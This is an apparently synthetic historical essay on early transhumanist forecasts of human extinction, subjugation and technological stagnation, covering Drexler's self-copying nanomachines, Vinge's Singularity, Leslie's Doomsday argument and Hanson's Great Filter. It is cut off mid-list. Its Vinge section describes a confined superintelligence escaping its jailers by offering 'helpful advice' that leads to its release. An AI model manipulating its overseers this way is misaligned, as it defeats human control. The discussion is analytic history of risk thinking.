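# Extinction, enslavement and stagnation in early transhumanist forecasts

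## Transhumanists around 2000 and the futures they feared

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human biological and mental limits. Its supporters hope for far longer lives, stronger minds and eventually posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond those of anyone alive now. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, some of them also worked out how the technologies they hoped for could ruin the human future. Humanity might die out, people might live under the lasting rule of machines or a few other people, or progress might stop. Several writers gave dates or probabilities for these outcomes, and a few outsiders joined the argument. The group was small and did much of its arguing by e-mail, and most of its members gathered around four organisations.

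### The organisations

The oldest group was the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. It aimed to prepare the world for nanotechnology rather than to promote transhumanism, but the audiences overlapped, and Drexler spoke at the extropians' first conference in 1994.

The extropians were a largely libertarian transhumanist group centred on California. Max More, a philosophy student who had moved there from Britain, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow and had coined the title as an informal opposite of "entropy". According to Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue had a print run of 50 copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute was founded in 1990 according to its closing letter, *Support our future* (2006), or in 1992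 according to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The list probably mattered more than the institute. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers about 256,000 messages over twenty years. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who wrote on the list, conceded that the quality varied but thought the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of printed books and journals.

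In early 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views, and hoped universities would take it seriously. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, dates the founding a year earlier and counts about 1,500 basic members by 2002.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came last. In September 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young extropian with no institution behind him, wrote to the list with a message titled *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asking how such bodies got their founders, funders and charters. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of his own institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to 27 July 2000. Its first mission was to build powerful AI, not to warn people about it. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an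 announcement that the Foresight Institute carried, Yudkowsky gave the long-term purpose as creating a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself until it surpassed human minds.

Two important figures in this history were not transhumanists. The philosopher John Leslie wrote a book on human extinction, *The End of the World* (1996), which transhumanists read and cited. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the expected technologies as seriously as any extropian did. In 2000 he concluded that people should give up research into the most dangerous of them, a proposal known as relinquishment. The extropians' political committee, set up in 2001, listed Joy among its "neo-Luddite" opponents.

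### The technologies they expected

Molecular nanotechnology is the anticipated ability to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Drexler's central device was the assembler, which Bostrom (2003) describes in the association's *Transhumanist FAQ*. A computer would steer one or more robotic arms too small to see under an ordinary microscope. An arm would grip a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and hold it there while a chemical reaction bonded it in place, then fetch the next one. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they join amino acids into proteins in the order set by a strand of RNA. Ribosomes make only proteins, but an advanced assembler could make almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler. If the number of assemblers doubled each round, one would become about a billion after thirty rounds. Because assemblers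 could multiply this way, advocates of the technology expected nearly free manufacturing but were also frightened by the idea.

In the simplest accident, known as grey goo, self-copying machines escape and consume living matter until none is left. Predators and competitors keep natural organisms in check, but Bostrom saw no reason to expect the same checks to hold back machines with a quite different chemistry. He still considered the accident a minor worry, because fairly simple engineering safeguards could make it very unlikely. He worried much more about machines deliberately designed to destroy. Both scenarios assume that assemblers are possible. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that non-biological ones are not. Bostrom replied in 2005 that nobody had published a technical critique finding a significant flaw in Drexler's work, though that is weaker evidence than a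 working machine would be.

In *FAQ: superintelligence*, posted to the extropian list in August 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He left open whether it would be a program, a network of computers or an augmented brain. The case for expecting one soon rested largely on estimates of the computing power needed to imitate a human brain. One estimate multiplied 100 billion neurons by a thousand connections each, a hundred signals a second and ten computer instructions per signal, which gives 10¹⁷ instructions a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the human retina and got 10¹⁴. In 2003 IBM was building a machine meant to reach about 2 × 10¹⁴, so hardware had nearly reached the lower figure, and the higher one seemed a couple of decades away. Bostrom admitted that nobody could say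 nearly as much about the software.

The Singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which events become hard to predict. The reasoning goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task could therefore design a still better machine, which could design another. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in 1993. The term combines the claim that change will be very fast with the claim that nothing can be known about what follows. Bostrom was right to separate them in the FAQ, because very fast change could still follow a foreseeable course, so the second claim needs its own argument.

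Uploading means copying a mind from a brain into a computer that reproduces its workings. Bostrom's history describes first scanning a brain in fine detail, either by having tiny machines take it apart or by putting thin slices under a microscope. The next steps are to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, add a working model of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be the same person, but two other properties matter more for the forecasts. An upload on a computer a thousand times faster than a brain would think a thousand times faster, which already makes it a modest kind of superintelligence. Uploads could also copy themselves, so resources could run short very quickly.

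### Extinction, control and stagnation

In the FAQ, Bostrom gives an example of how humanity could go extinct, in which a terrorist group or a single psychopath obtains destructive nanomachines before anyone has built a defence.

In a controlled future, humans survive, but machines, a state or a small group rule or use them indefinitely, with enslavement as the extreme case. In an example from the FAQ, the programmers of the first superintelligence, or the company that paid for it, might build it to serve only themselves, and would then permanently set the terms on which everyone else lived.

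In a stalled future, humans survive and may be free, but technological progress stops or slows for a very long time. A nuclear war could cause this if the survivors never rebuilt a civilisation capable of growth. So could a successful campaign against new technology. Few people outside the movement would have called such a campaign a disaster, but the Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom and several dozen collaborators began drafting in 1998, calls both the loss of technology's benefits through needless prohibitions and the extinction of intelligent life "tragic". Bostrom's 2002 term "existential risk" means a threat that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so it can include extinction, enslavement and stagnation.

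These categories overlap. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depict controlled futures, but as Bostrom notes in his history, the rulers in both hold back science because discoveries might upset the social order. A lasting world state could do the same, making its future both controlled and stagnant. Control can also turn into extinction. Goertzel, an AI researcher who sympathised with the extropians' views on technology but disliked their politics, imagined "cyborg despots" who sell air by the cubic metre and reason that, since humans are going to become obsolete anyway, it hardly matters whether someone kills them off now.

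Transhumanists differed even on whether human extinction would be a failure. In 1993 the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec what robots would do to society, and Moravec answered that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and that what counts in the long run is what is left over. Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Still, by the measure Moravec gave, a world of flourishing robots and no humans would be close to a success, though by another it would be a total loss. Bostrom disagreed with Moravec in the FAQ, writing that the aim was to give existing people the option of becoming posthuman, not to replace them.

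### Libertarians and social democrats

How writers ranked these futures depended a good deal on their politics. Until 2000, More's list of extropian principles included "spontaneous order", the belief that free markets and voluntary arrangements produce order without a state. Hughes describes a milieu that regarded government and any form of egalitarianism as threats to self-transformation. Goertzel found that extropian doctrine explicitly ruled out socialist members. Personal experience could also shape these views. Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, who had left the Soviet Union illegally, thought government almost entirely evil. Yudkowsky, who signed his e-mails "Voting for Libertarians", traced his libertarianism to a childhood in which loving parents tried to help him and made things worse.

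Goertzel and Hughes both had a stake in the matter. Goertzel had once suggested on the list that compassion might be an ethical universal, made no headway, and left when his free month ended. Hughes was the World Transhumanist Association's secretary and wanted the movement to shed its "anarcho-capitalist roots", and some extropians suspected him of trying to turn the association into a vehicle for the left. The firmest evidence is a poll of the extropian list in February and March 2002, in which a majority, 56%, chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance", and 18% placed themselves between American liberalism and the left. Hughes, who reports the poll, doesn't give the number of respondents. By then Max More had replaced "spontaneous order" with the milder "open society" and denied that his philosophy was libertarian.

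The other wing wanted more government. Hughes argued that only publicly accountable regulation could make the new technologies safe and spread them fairly. In a 1996 series of essays on "nanosocialism", David Berube argued that the danger of malicious or accidental misuse was grave enough to require strong state intervention. Bostrom was more cautious in his FAQ, but he recommended progressive taxation to any society that finds its inequalities unacceptable, and he looked to a stronger international rule of law to protect ordinary humans from enhanced ones. Some transhumanists could therefore see a powerful world authority as a safeguard while others saw it as a catastrophe, so they would count different outcomes when estimating the chance of a controlled future.

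Hughes also accuses extropians of generally dismissing catastrophe as easy to fix or as an acceptable sacrifice. That may be true of most messages on the list, but it doesn't describe the better-known contributors, including Bostrom, who in 1998 had named the extinction of intelligent life as one prospect.

### Putting a number on it

The extinction probabilities in this literature are subjective, because human extinctions can't be counted the way an insurer counts house fires. Each figure expresses how strongly one person believes that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Bets can make such beliefs more precise. If a ticket pays one dollar when an event occurs, someone who thinks 20 cents is a fair price, whether buying or selling, gives the event a probability of 20%. Robin Hanson, an economist on the extropian list, wanted to build an institution around such bets, and Bostrom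 (1998) describes the scheme enthusiastically in *What is Transhumanism?*. People would trade bets on disputed claims about science and technology, and the prices would serve as a consensus estimate. An experimental version was already running on "credibility points" instead of money. The scheme would work better for predicting the arrival of a new technology than for predicting extinction, because no one would survive extinction to collect the winnings.

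Many forecasts of the time can't be settled because it isn't clear what would count as their coming true. The 2002 poll asked extropians when they expected "the next major breakthrough or shakeup" that would radically reshape humanity's future. The average answer, 2017, can't be marked right or wrong because the question never specified what would qualify. Bostrom's 1998 "Technology Postulate" has a rough deadline of about seventy years, but it would be met if several items from a long list, or other changes "equally profound", became feasible. He called it falsifiable, but it barely is, because it allows for changes that aren't on the list.

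A risk estimate without a deadline is as hard to interpret as one that doesn't specify the event. If the chance of a disaster is the same number *p* every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of half a percent a year comes to about 5% over a decade, 39% over a century and 92% over five hundred years, so a figure of 39% with no period attached is almost no guide to the present danger. In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the probability of existential disaster below 20%, and he warned that any such figure has a large subjective component. His estimate covered the period until humanity gets the opportunity to become posthuman, which has no fixed date. If that opportunity comes in fifty years, a 20% risk works out at about 0.45% a year; if it takes three hundred, at about 0.07%. The FAQ also reports a common guess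 among enthusiasts that the first assembler would arrive around 2018, "give or take a decade", which specifies an event and a period but no probability.

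## Drexler and Vinge on extinction and subjection, 1986–1993

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) and Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describe most of the disasters that later forecasters ranked or put numbers on. Drexler wrote about self-copying machines that could wipe out life, and states that could watch all their people or do without them. Vinge thought that machines cleverer than people might bring something worse than extinction. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but neither he nor Drexler gave odds for any of these disasters.

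### Self-copying machines as accidents and as weapons

Drexler imagined a self-copying machine of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second and so copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines (2³⁶). A billion carbon atoms weigh roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the machines would together weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth after a little over a day and a half. Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before then, which means that the supply of chemicals, rather than copying speed, would limit their growth.

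Drexler argued that self-replicating machines could also outcompete living things, because their designers would not be limited to proteins. He pictured artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell, crowding out real ones, and tough artificial bacteria that eat almost anything and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He reported that people in the field already called this the grey goo problem. The name was meant to stress that machines able to replace all life might be less interesting than crabgrass, though they need not be grey or gooey. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces fears of runaway machine life back to the 1910s, but credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular machines. The "matter of days" is the weakest part of the forecast, because the calculation of copying speed ignores the need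 to find fuel and spread across oceans.

By 1991 Drexler was playing down the risk of runaway self-copying machines. His second book, *Unbounding the Future*, written with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, argues in the chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* that a little care can prevent such accidents completely. To cause one, someone would have to build a tough machine that eats anything and copies itself, then rely on a timer to stop it. The book compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch, and says manufacturers have no reason to do it. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, pointed out that bacteria make all twenty amino acids because they live in a hostile world. In a factory, where someone delivers the parts, the same ability would waste time and energy. The book's proposed design rule is never to build a self-copying machine that can run on an abundant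 natural compound. It says a machine that obeyed this rule could no more go wild than a car could start refuelling itself from tree sap.

The same chapter says that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines. The news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) presented this as an admission by Drexler in a new paper, though he had published it thirteen years earlier. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" but insisted that advanced nanotechnology still raised serious concerns.

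Most of those concerns were about deliberate use. Wrecking the Earth with nuclear bombs takes rare isotopes and a lot of special equipment, whereas a self-copying weapon could start from a speck of ordinary elements. Drexler expected states to be interested in programmable "germs", and the 1991 chapter puts the time from a working prototype to mass production at a matter of days. That short interval is the basis of the arms-race argument that Yudkowsky later weighed against the dangers of AI.

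A weapon that eats everything would eat its owner's country too, and *Unbounding the Future* (1991) concedes that even armies have almost no incentive to build one. Extinction by weapon would therefore require a war that gets out of hand or a person who acts "out of sheer spite". The book did not regard terrorism as an immediate concern, because nerve gas was easier to make than nanoweapons would be and terrorists had not destroyed a city with it. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The attack weakens the book's reassurance that terrorists lack the motive for mass killing, although the sect also found such killing harder than it had hoped.

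### States that can do without people

Drexler observed that a bomb can only destroy things, while nanomachines and AI could also be used to infiltrate and govern a country. Secret police can bug many rooms, but they need people to listen. Cheap manufacturing would let them put a listening device in every room, and programs that understand speech would replace the listeners. A state could also use molecular tools to drug or lobotomise its whole population. Drexler thought the motive was not new, since governments already spied on, tortured and drugged people.

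Drexler wrote that most people in most states are "workers, larval workers, or worker-rearers": adults who make, move or grow things, children who will do so later, and parents who bring them up. Assemblers would take over making things, and advanced AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. A state could then discard anyone, and in principle everyone, and still prosper.

The outcome then depends on whom the state serves. A democracy that no longer needed people as taxpayers or officials could let them live as they liked. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, another chapter of the 1991 book, anticipates people having "a wealthy lifestyle while doing whatever they please". Today most people get their share of what an economy produces by working. Without work, they would need property or a political right to a share. They would also have lost the power to strike,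 which has often helped them win such rights.

A state that exists to exploit its subjects would have no further reason to keep them. Drexler pointed out that twentieth-century totalitarian states killed millions of people even though they needed workers and found mass killing expensive and troublesome. He thought such states might eliminate people wholesale once both restraints were gone. He found some consolation in this, because a state able to enslave people biologically would probably kill them instead.

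### A lead for the democracies, and active shields

Drexler considered several ways of halting the research and rejected them all. If some scientists abstain, others will do the work. If one country bans it, countries without a ban take the lead. A treaty would need inspectors who could find laboratories much smaller than a uranium plant, and imposing a ban by force would mean subduing nuclear-armed rivals. The 1991 chapter adds that, short of complete success, a campaign against the research does more harm the more it succeeds. Moderate success drives the work out of universities into corporate and military laboratories, greater success drives it into secret programmes, and near-total success leaves it to the most repressive governments. Complete success would require stopping the work in Iran, Israel, the part of Colombia under the Medellín cartel and, eventually, suburban garages used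 by teenagers.

As evidence that controls are imperfect, Drexler counts at least seven countries that had set off nuclear devices. Since then, only Pakistan and North Korea have openly joined them, fewer than the chapter would lead one to expect. But inspectors can look for enriched uranium, and Drexler worried that assemblers would need no material that scarce.

Drexler wanted a group of cooperating democracies to develop assemblers first, with enough of a lead to build defences before anyone could attack. The 1991 chapter also recommends joint research programmes with rival countries, so that each side could inspect the other's work from the inside.

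The main defence would be an active shield, a network of nanomachines spread through the environment that would detect and destroy hostile ones, much as white blood cells deal with bacteria. Defenders who prepared would have an advantage, because their machines could already be everywhere, while an attacker's would start out few and have to multiply. To study possible threats, researchers could build dangerous designs in sealed laboratories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which would let only information out. A wall one centimetre thick around such a laboratory is like a wall kilometres thick around a person.

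Nanotechnology Now's *The Superswarm Option* (2004) calls the shield concept "seemingly suicidal", understandably, since the shield would itself be a worldwide population of armed machines. If it mistook living cells for enemies, it could cause something like an autoimmune disease throughout the biosphere. Whoever decided what counted as hostile would also hold power over everyone, so a defence against extinction could bring about a controlled future. The 1991 authors recognised this political problem, remarking that the people who do the watching "often aren't very well watched" and quoting the policy commentator James Bennett's warning against "an overbearing international regime". A later Foresight Institute text, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, proposes "multipolar" active shields, a name that implies several centres of control.

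The authors called protection against new nanoweapons by far the greatest challenge they discussed, and they saw regulation mainly as a way to gain time for it. They came closest to giving odds at the start of the chapter, where they answered "a clear yes" to whether well-meaning people can use nanotechnology safely and "an apprehensive maybe" to whether the world can keep the peace.

### Vinge's worse fate than extinction

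Vinge shared most of Drexler's expectations but doubted his remedies. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He concluded that if superhuman intelligence is possible, someone will build it, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it.

The argument from competition doesn't quite follow. A government that believed the last step would destroy winner and loser alike would gain nothing by taking it first. The argument is more convincing about the many smaller steps before it, each of which brings an advantage, provided that nobody can tell which step is the last. Vinge did think the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

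Drexler had hoped to confine such minds, or bind them with rules, so that people could examine their results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about half a minute of outside time, and within a few such years could surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge also argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

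In a couple of paragraphs on what might follow, Vinge names human extinction as one possibility, citing Drexler's thought that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. But "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility", he writes, and he asks the reader to consider the different ways people treat animals. He finds some of the cruder physical abuses implausible, but he worries that a posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, running devices or serving as low-level parts of a larger mind. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like humans, but with a devotion to one task that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". None of these minds need be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

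This is extinction by a biological measure and enslavement by a broader one. Whether it is worse than extinction alone depends on what the minds feel. Vinge describes some of them as self-aware but doesn't claim that they suffer, and a mind made to want a single task might be content with it. Many readers would find that contentment horrible too, but that is a judgement about dignity, which Vinge leaves to them.

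Vinge saw little reason to count on mercy. I. J. Good had suggested a rule that Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought the rule wonderful but found it hard to say what a superior being would gain by obeying it. Enhancing human minds instead of building artificial ones was not clearly safer, since it might create "a rather sinister elite" shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. Even in his best case, people who chose to stay unaltered would live in a controlled future without knowing it, though they would be treated kindly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

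### Whether a ruler would kill, neglect or enslave

Drexler expected people to be killed, whereas Vinge feared they would be enslaved, and the disagreement is partly about economics. A slave is worth keeping for work only if the work brings in more than the slave's upkeep costs and no machine does it more cheaply. Suppose food and guards cost ten dollars a day and a robot does the same job for one. Using the slave then costs the owner nine dollars a day more, however skilled the slave is. If machines can do everything people do for less than it costs to keep a person alive, there is no longer an economic reason to keep slaves for their labor.

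That removes the ruler's motive to enslave people for labour, but it doesn't create a motive to kill them. The ruler could leave them alone. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection that Robin Hanson put online, expected a small part of humanity to take off and most people to be barely affected. But the same contributor thought the few who left would still have to protect their physical safety and their supplies against "outraged humanity". People with nothing to sell can still be dangerous, and they occupy land and use energy that a ruler may want. Many wild animal species have died out because people wanted their habitat, without anyone wishing them harm.

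If a ruler does regard people as a threat, Drexler's own premises weaken his conclusion, because the technology that would make genocide easy would also make total surveillance easy. The choice would then depend on what the ruler wants, and rulers have wanted subjects for reasons besides labour, including worship, obedience and cruelty. When tractors replaced farm horses, the number of horses fell sharply, but people kept some for sport and company. The historical evidence about humans is inconclusive. The totalitarian states that Drexler cites killed millions and kept many more alive under their control, but they all needed workers, so they aren't evidence of what such a state would do if it needed none.

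Rulers might acquire total surveillance while they still need a workforce, because a program that understands speech is easier to build than one that replaces engineers. By the time machines made people superfluous, the regime would already control them completely. It might then kill them, or carry on as before out of habit or caution.

Vinge's scenario largely avoids the economic objection because its workers are manufactured minds that don't need food or housing. The objection is strong only against keeping biological humans as a labour force. Anyone who describes machines enslaving living people, as the nanotechnology writer Mike Treder later did, has to give the machines a motive other than labour.

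### If the Singularity never comes

In 1993 Vinge allowed that superhuman intelligence might never arrive. Most participants at a workshop the year before had thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. Closing that gap would take about fifty years at one doubling every eighteen months, and Vinge doubted that the doublings would last. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complex work. People would probably see the result as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. By contrast, Drexler and his co-authors imagined growth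 stopping in an impoverished world in the "Ordinary Expectations" scenario of the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) again considered how the Singularity might fail to happen, this time because of software. In his scenario, projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop buying chips they can't use, and manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier stands in their way. Nanotechnological assemblers never appear either, because they would have needed something like AI. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly nerds in care homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity had gone.

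Vinge saw a few futures that might follow if humanity survives the century. A return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, made worse by environmental stress, could destroy civilisation. More hopefully, population might decline peacefully, with everyone becoming well off and people having thousands of years to absorb what they already know. Vinge thought the species would probably still become something greater eventually, so this golden age would only delay that change, though for a very long time. He considered it much less plausible than what he called the Wheel of Time, in which civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers, unless one of them kills everybody.

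This makes stagnation a route to extinction as well as an alternative to it. If each disaster had a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. The Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised Vinge's main concern as humans running only one "perilously narrow experiment" on Earth. He proposed self-sufficient settlements elsewhere, starting with much cheaper launches.

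He hadn't given up on his original forecast. In the same talk he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". This ranks the Singularity first only among futures without a catastrophe, so someone could agree and still think catastrophe more likely than not.

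## Leslie and Hanson on estimating extinction from indirect evidence, 1996–1998

Drexler and Vinge gave no odds for the disasters they described, but in *The End of the World* (1996) the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 30%. He relied partly on the Doomsday argument, which treats the number of people who have lived so far as evidence about humanity's future. In the same year the economist Robin Hanson warned the extropian list that the absence of visible alien civilizations might also be evidence of danger ahead. Neither argument depends on a forecast about any particular technology, so even someone who thought nanotechnology safe or impossible had to deal with them. When Bostrom ranked such risks in 2002, he drew on both arguments and on his own argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.

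### Leslie's survey of threats

Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer, lists 23 risks from Leslie's book in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). They range from nuclear war, disease and asteroids to an unwillingness to rear children. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears among both the natural and the man-made disasters.

In an article that February, Leslie explained why he took some of the stranger risks seriously. When the rabbit disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 rabbits it infected. A physics experiment at very high energy might jolt a field that fills space out of its present state, as a shove sends a ball out of a hollow and down a hill. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away, much later than most transhumanists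 expected. He worried more about ordinary computers, which already helped control nuclear weapons, and about AI researchers who thought it might be good if machines replaced everybody. He doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and without consciousness they would have no lives worth living.

The book rates the chance of surviving five centuries as "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Leslie is more pessimistic in the article, where he raises his initial estimate of the extinction risk from about 5% to 40% after taking the Doomsday argument into account. Bracewell complained that, after so much technical discussion, Leslie told readers only what he felt inclined to say and never combined the separate risks. Leslie's excuse was that the total could not exceed 100%, but separate dangers can be combined in the same way as a risk repeated every year, so ten independent ones with a 3% chance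 each give a total of about 26%. Such a calculation would still have made Leslie's estimate look firmer than it was, because his inputs were guesses and the dangers aren't independent. A nuclear war, for example, would make a deadly epidemic more likely.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom suggests another reason for caution about such figures: people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

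### The Doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but didn't publish it. Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Bostrom explains it with a thought experiment in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*. A coin toss decides whether there will be ten people or a hundred, each in a numbered cubicle, and you find yourself in cubicle 7. You had a one in ten chance of being there if there are ten people, and a one in a hundred chance if there are a hundred. Since the coin toss made both group sizes equally likely, you should now be about 91% confident that there are only ten of you. This reasoning treats you as a random draw from everyone who exists, a premise Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption.

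The human equivalent of a cubicle number is a birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. For people alive around 2000 it is roughly 60 billion. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book on such reasoning, Bostrom compares two possible totals for all the humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose that, after studying wars, asteroids and the rest, you give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. A rank of 60 billion is possible either way. But your chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is, which is a thousand times less. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

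5 × 1,000 : 95 × 1 = 5,000 : 95

The probability of the smaller total is now 5,000 ÷ 5,095, or about 98%, although you have learned nothing new about wars or asteroids.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a simpler version in 1993. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of it. In that case, its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Gott took the human species to be about 200,000 years old. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) reports that this gave it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott also applied the rule to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. The rule gave it between eleven weeks and 312 more years, and it fell twenty years later. Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores everything else a person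 knows. Someone with a truckload of explosives and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't use the monument's age to predict how long it will stand.

### Why Leslie's estimate is far below 98%

Leslie's move from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 13, not by 1,000. He gives his own reason for restraint in *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999), where he allows for "a weakened form" of the argument because the world is probably indeterministic. An urn holds a definite number of balls before anyone draws one, but if the future is open, there is not yet a definite number of humans to draw from. Bostrom says in a footnote that he doesn't accept this point.

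The 98% also depends on allowing only two totals, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the most obvious problem with the calculation. If you add a total of 2 trillion and give the three totals, from smallest to largest, initial probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, the same update raises the smallest to about 52%. Most of the remaining probability goes to the 2 trillion total.

A total of 200 billion births also does not imply extinction within five centuries. Another 140 billion births would remain, which would take more than a thousand years at the present rate of roughly 130 million a year. Someone could therefore accept the full 98% and still expect people to be around in 2500. Times Higher Education's *'Doom soon' scenarios* defines "soon" as soon enough for galactic colonisation "to have scarcely got started", without giving a date.

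### Objections to the Doomsday argument

In *Apocalypse not just now*, published in the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg based his criticism of Leslie's book on the point that nobody drew living people from an urn. If the first 100 billion people would have been the same individuals however long humanity lasted, you would have had your present birth rank in any case, so it is no evidence about the total number of people. If instead you could have been born at any point in human history, a short history might not have included you at all, whereas ball number 3 is certain to be in Leslie's urn whether the urn holds ten balls or a hundred.

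Olum included the risk of never being born in the calculation. A long history with a thousand times as many people gives you a thousand times the chance of existing. Your existence therefore favours the long history by 1,000 to 1, which exactly cancels the effect of your birth rank and leaves the 5% estimate unchanged. Bostrom calls this extra premise the self-indication assumption. Leslie replied that you should consider only when you would expect to find yourself, given that you were born.

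Olum's premise is awkward too, because it favours any theory that puts more observers in the universe. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) apply a closely related rule to a prisoner who has spent her whole life in a cell. She starts with a very open mind about how readily life begins and ends up 99.9% sure that it begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They reject that rule and accept the shift towards smaller human totals. They call the shift mild and expect good independent evidence to outweigh it, though it still favours the smaller of Bostrom's two totals by a factor of a thousand.

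Accepting the shift also has strange consequences. Olum borrows an example from Bostrom in which a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and damaging the Earth without killing everyone. Humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if the star explodes, and not otherwise. An explosion would then lead to an enormous future population, making everyone alive today exceptionally early among all humans who will ever live. By Leslie's reasoning, the resolution therefore makes the explosion less likely, even though it has no physical effect on the star.

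Writers also disagree about the reference class, the group from which a person should count as a random draw. Leslie thought people could choose it to suit their question. Bostrom objected that different choices give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, one class could be all humans, and another could be people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. If both groups will die out together, they should yield the same probability of extinction by 2100, but they don't. Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question.

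Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but not for any simple reason. To justify the one-in-200-billion figure, its defenders need to describe a situation in which people know everything relevant about the dangers but not their own birth rank, and he found no description that worked. A thousandfold change in the odds is hard to defend while the premises are still in dispute. Leslie's smaller adjustment is more sensible, even if his reason for it is doubtful.

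### Hanson's Great Filter

The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life might have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that this conflict bears on humanity's own chances of survival.

Hanson first observes that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. Some of our descendants would probably spread to the stars once they could, even if most preferred to stay at home. Within a million years, a short time by cosmic standards, they might be expanding at close to the speed of light. Their work would be visible from far away, because a swarm of solar collectors around a star changes the light coming from it. Yet astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by physics alone. He concludes that none of the billion trillion stars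 in our past universe has produced such an expansion.

He divides the path from dead matter to that expansion into nine steps:

1. The right star system
2. A molecule, such as RNA, that can reproduce
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

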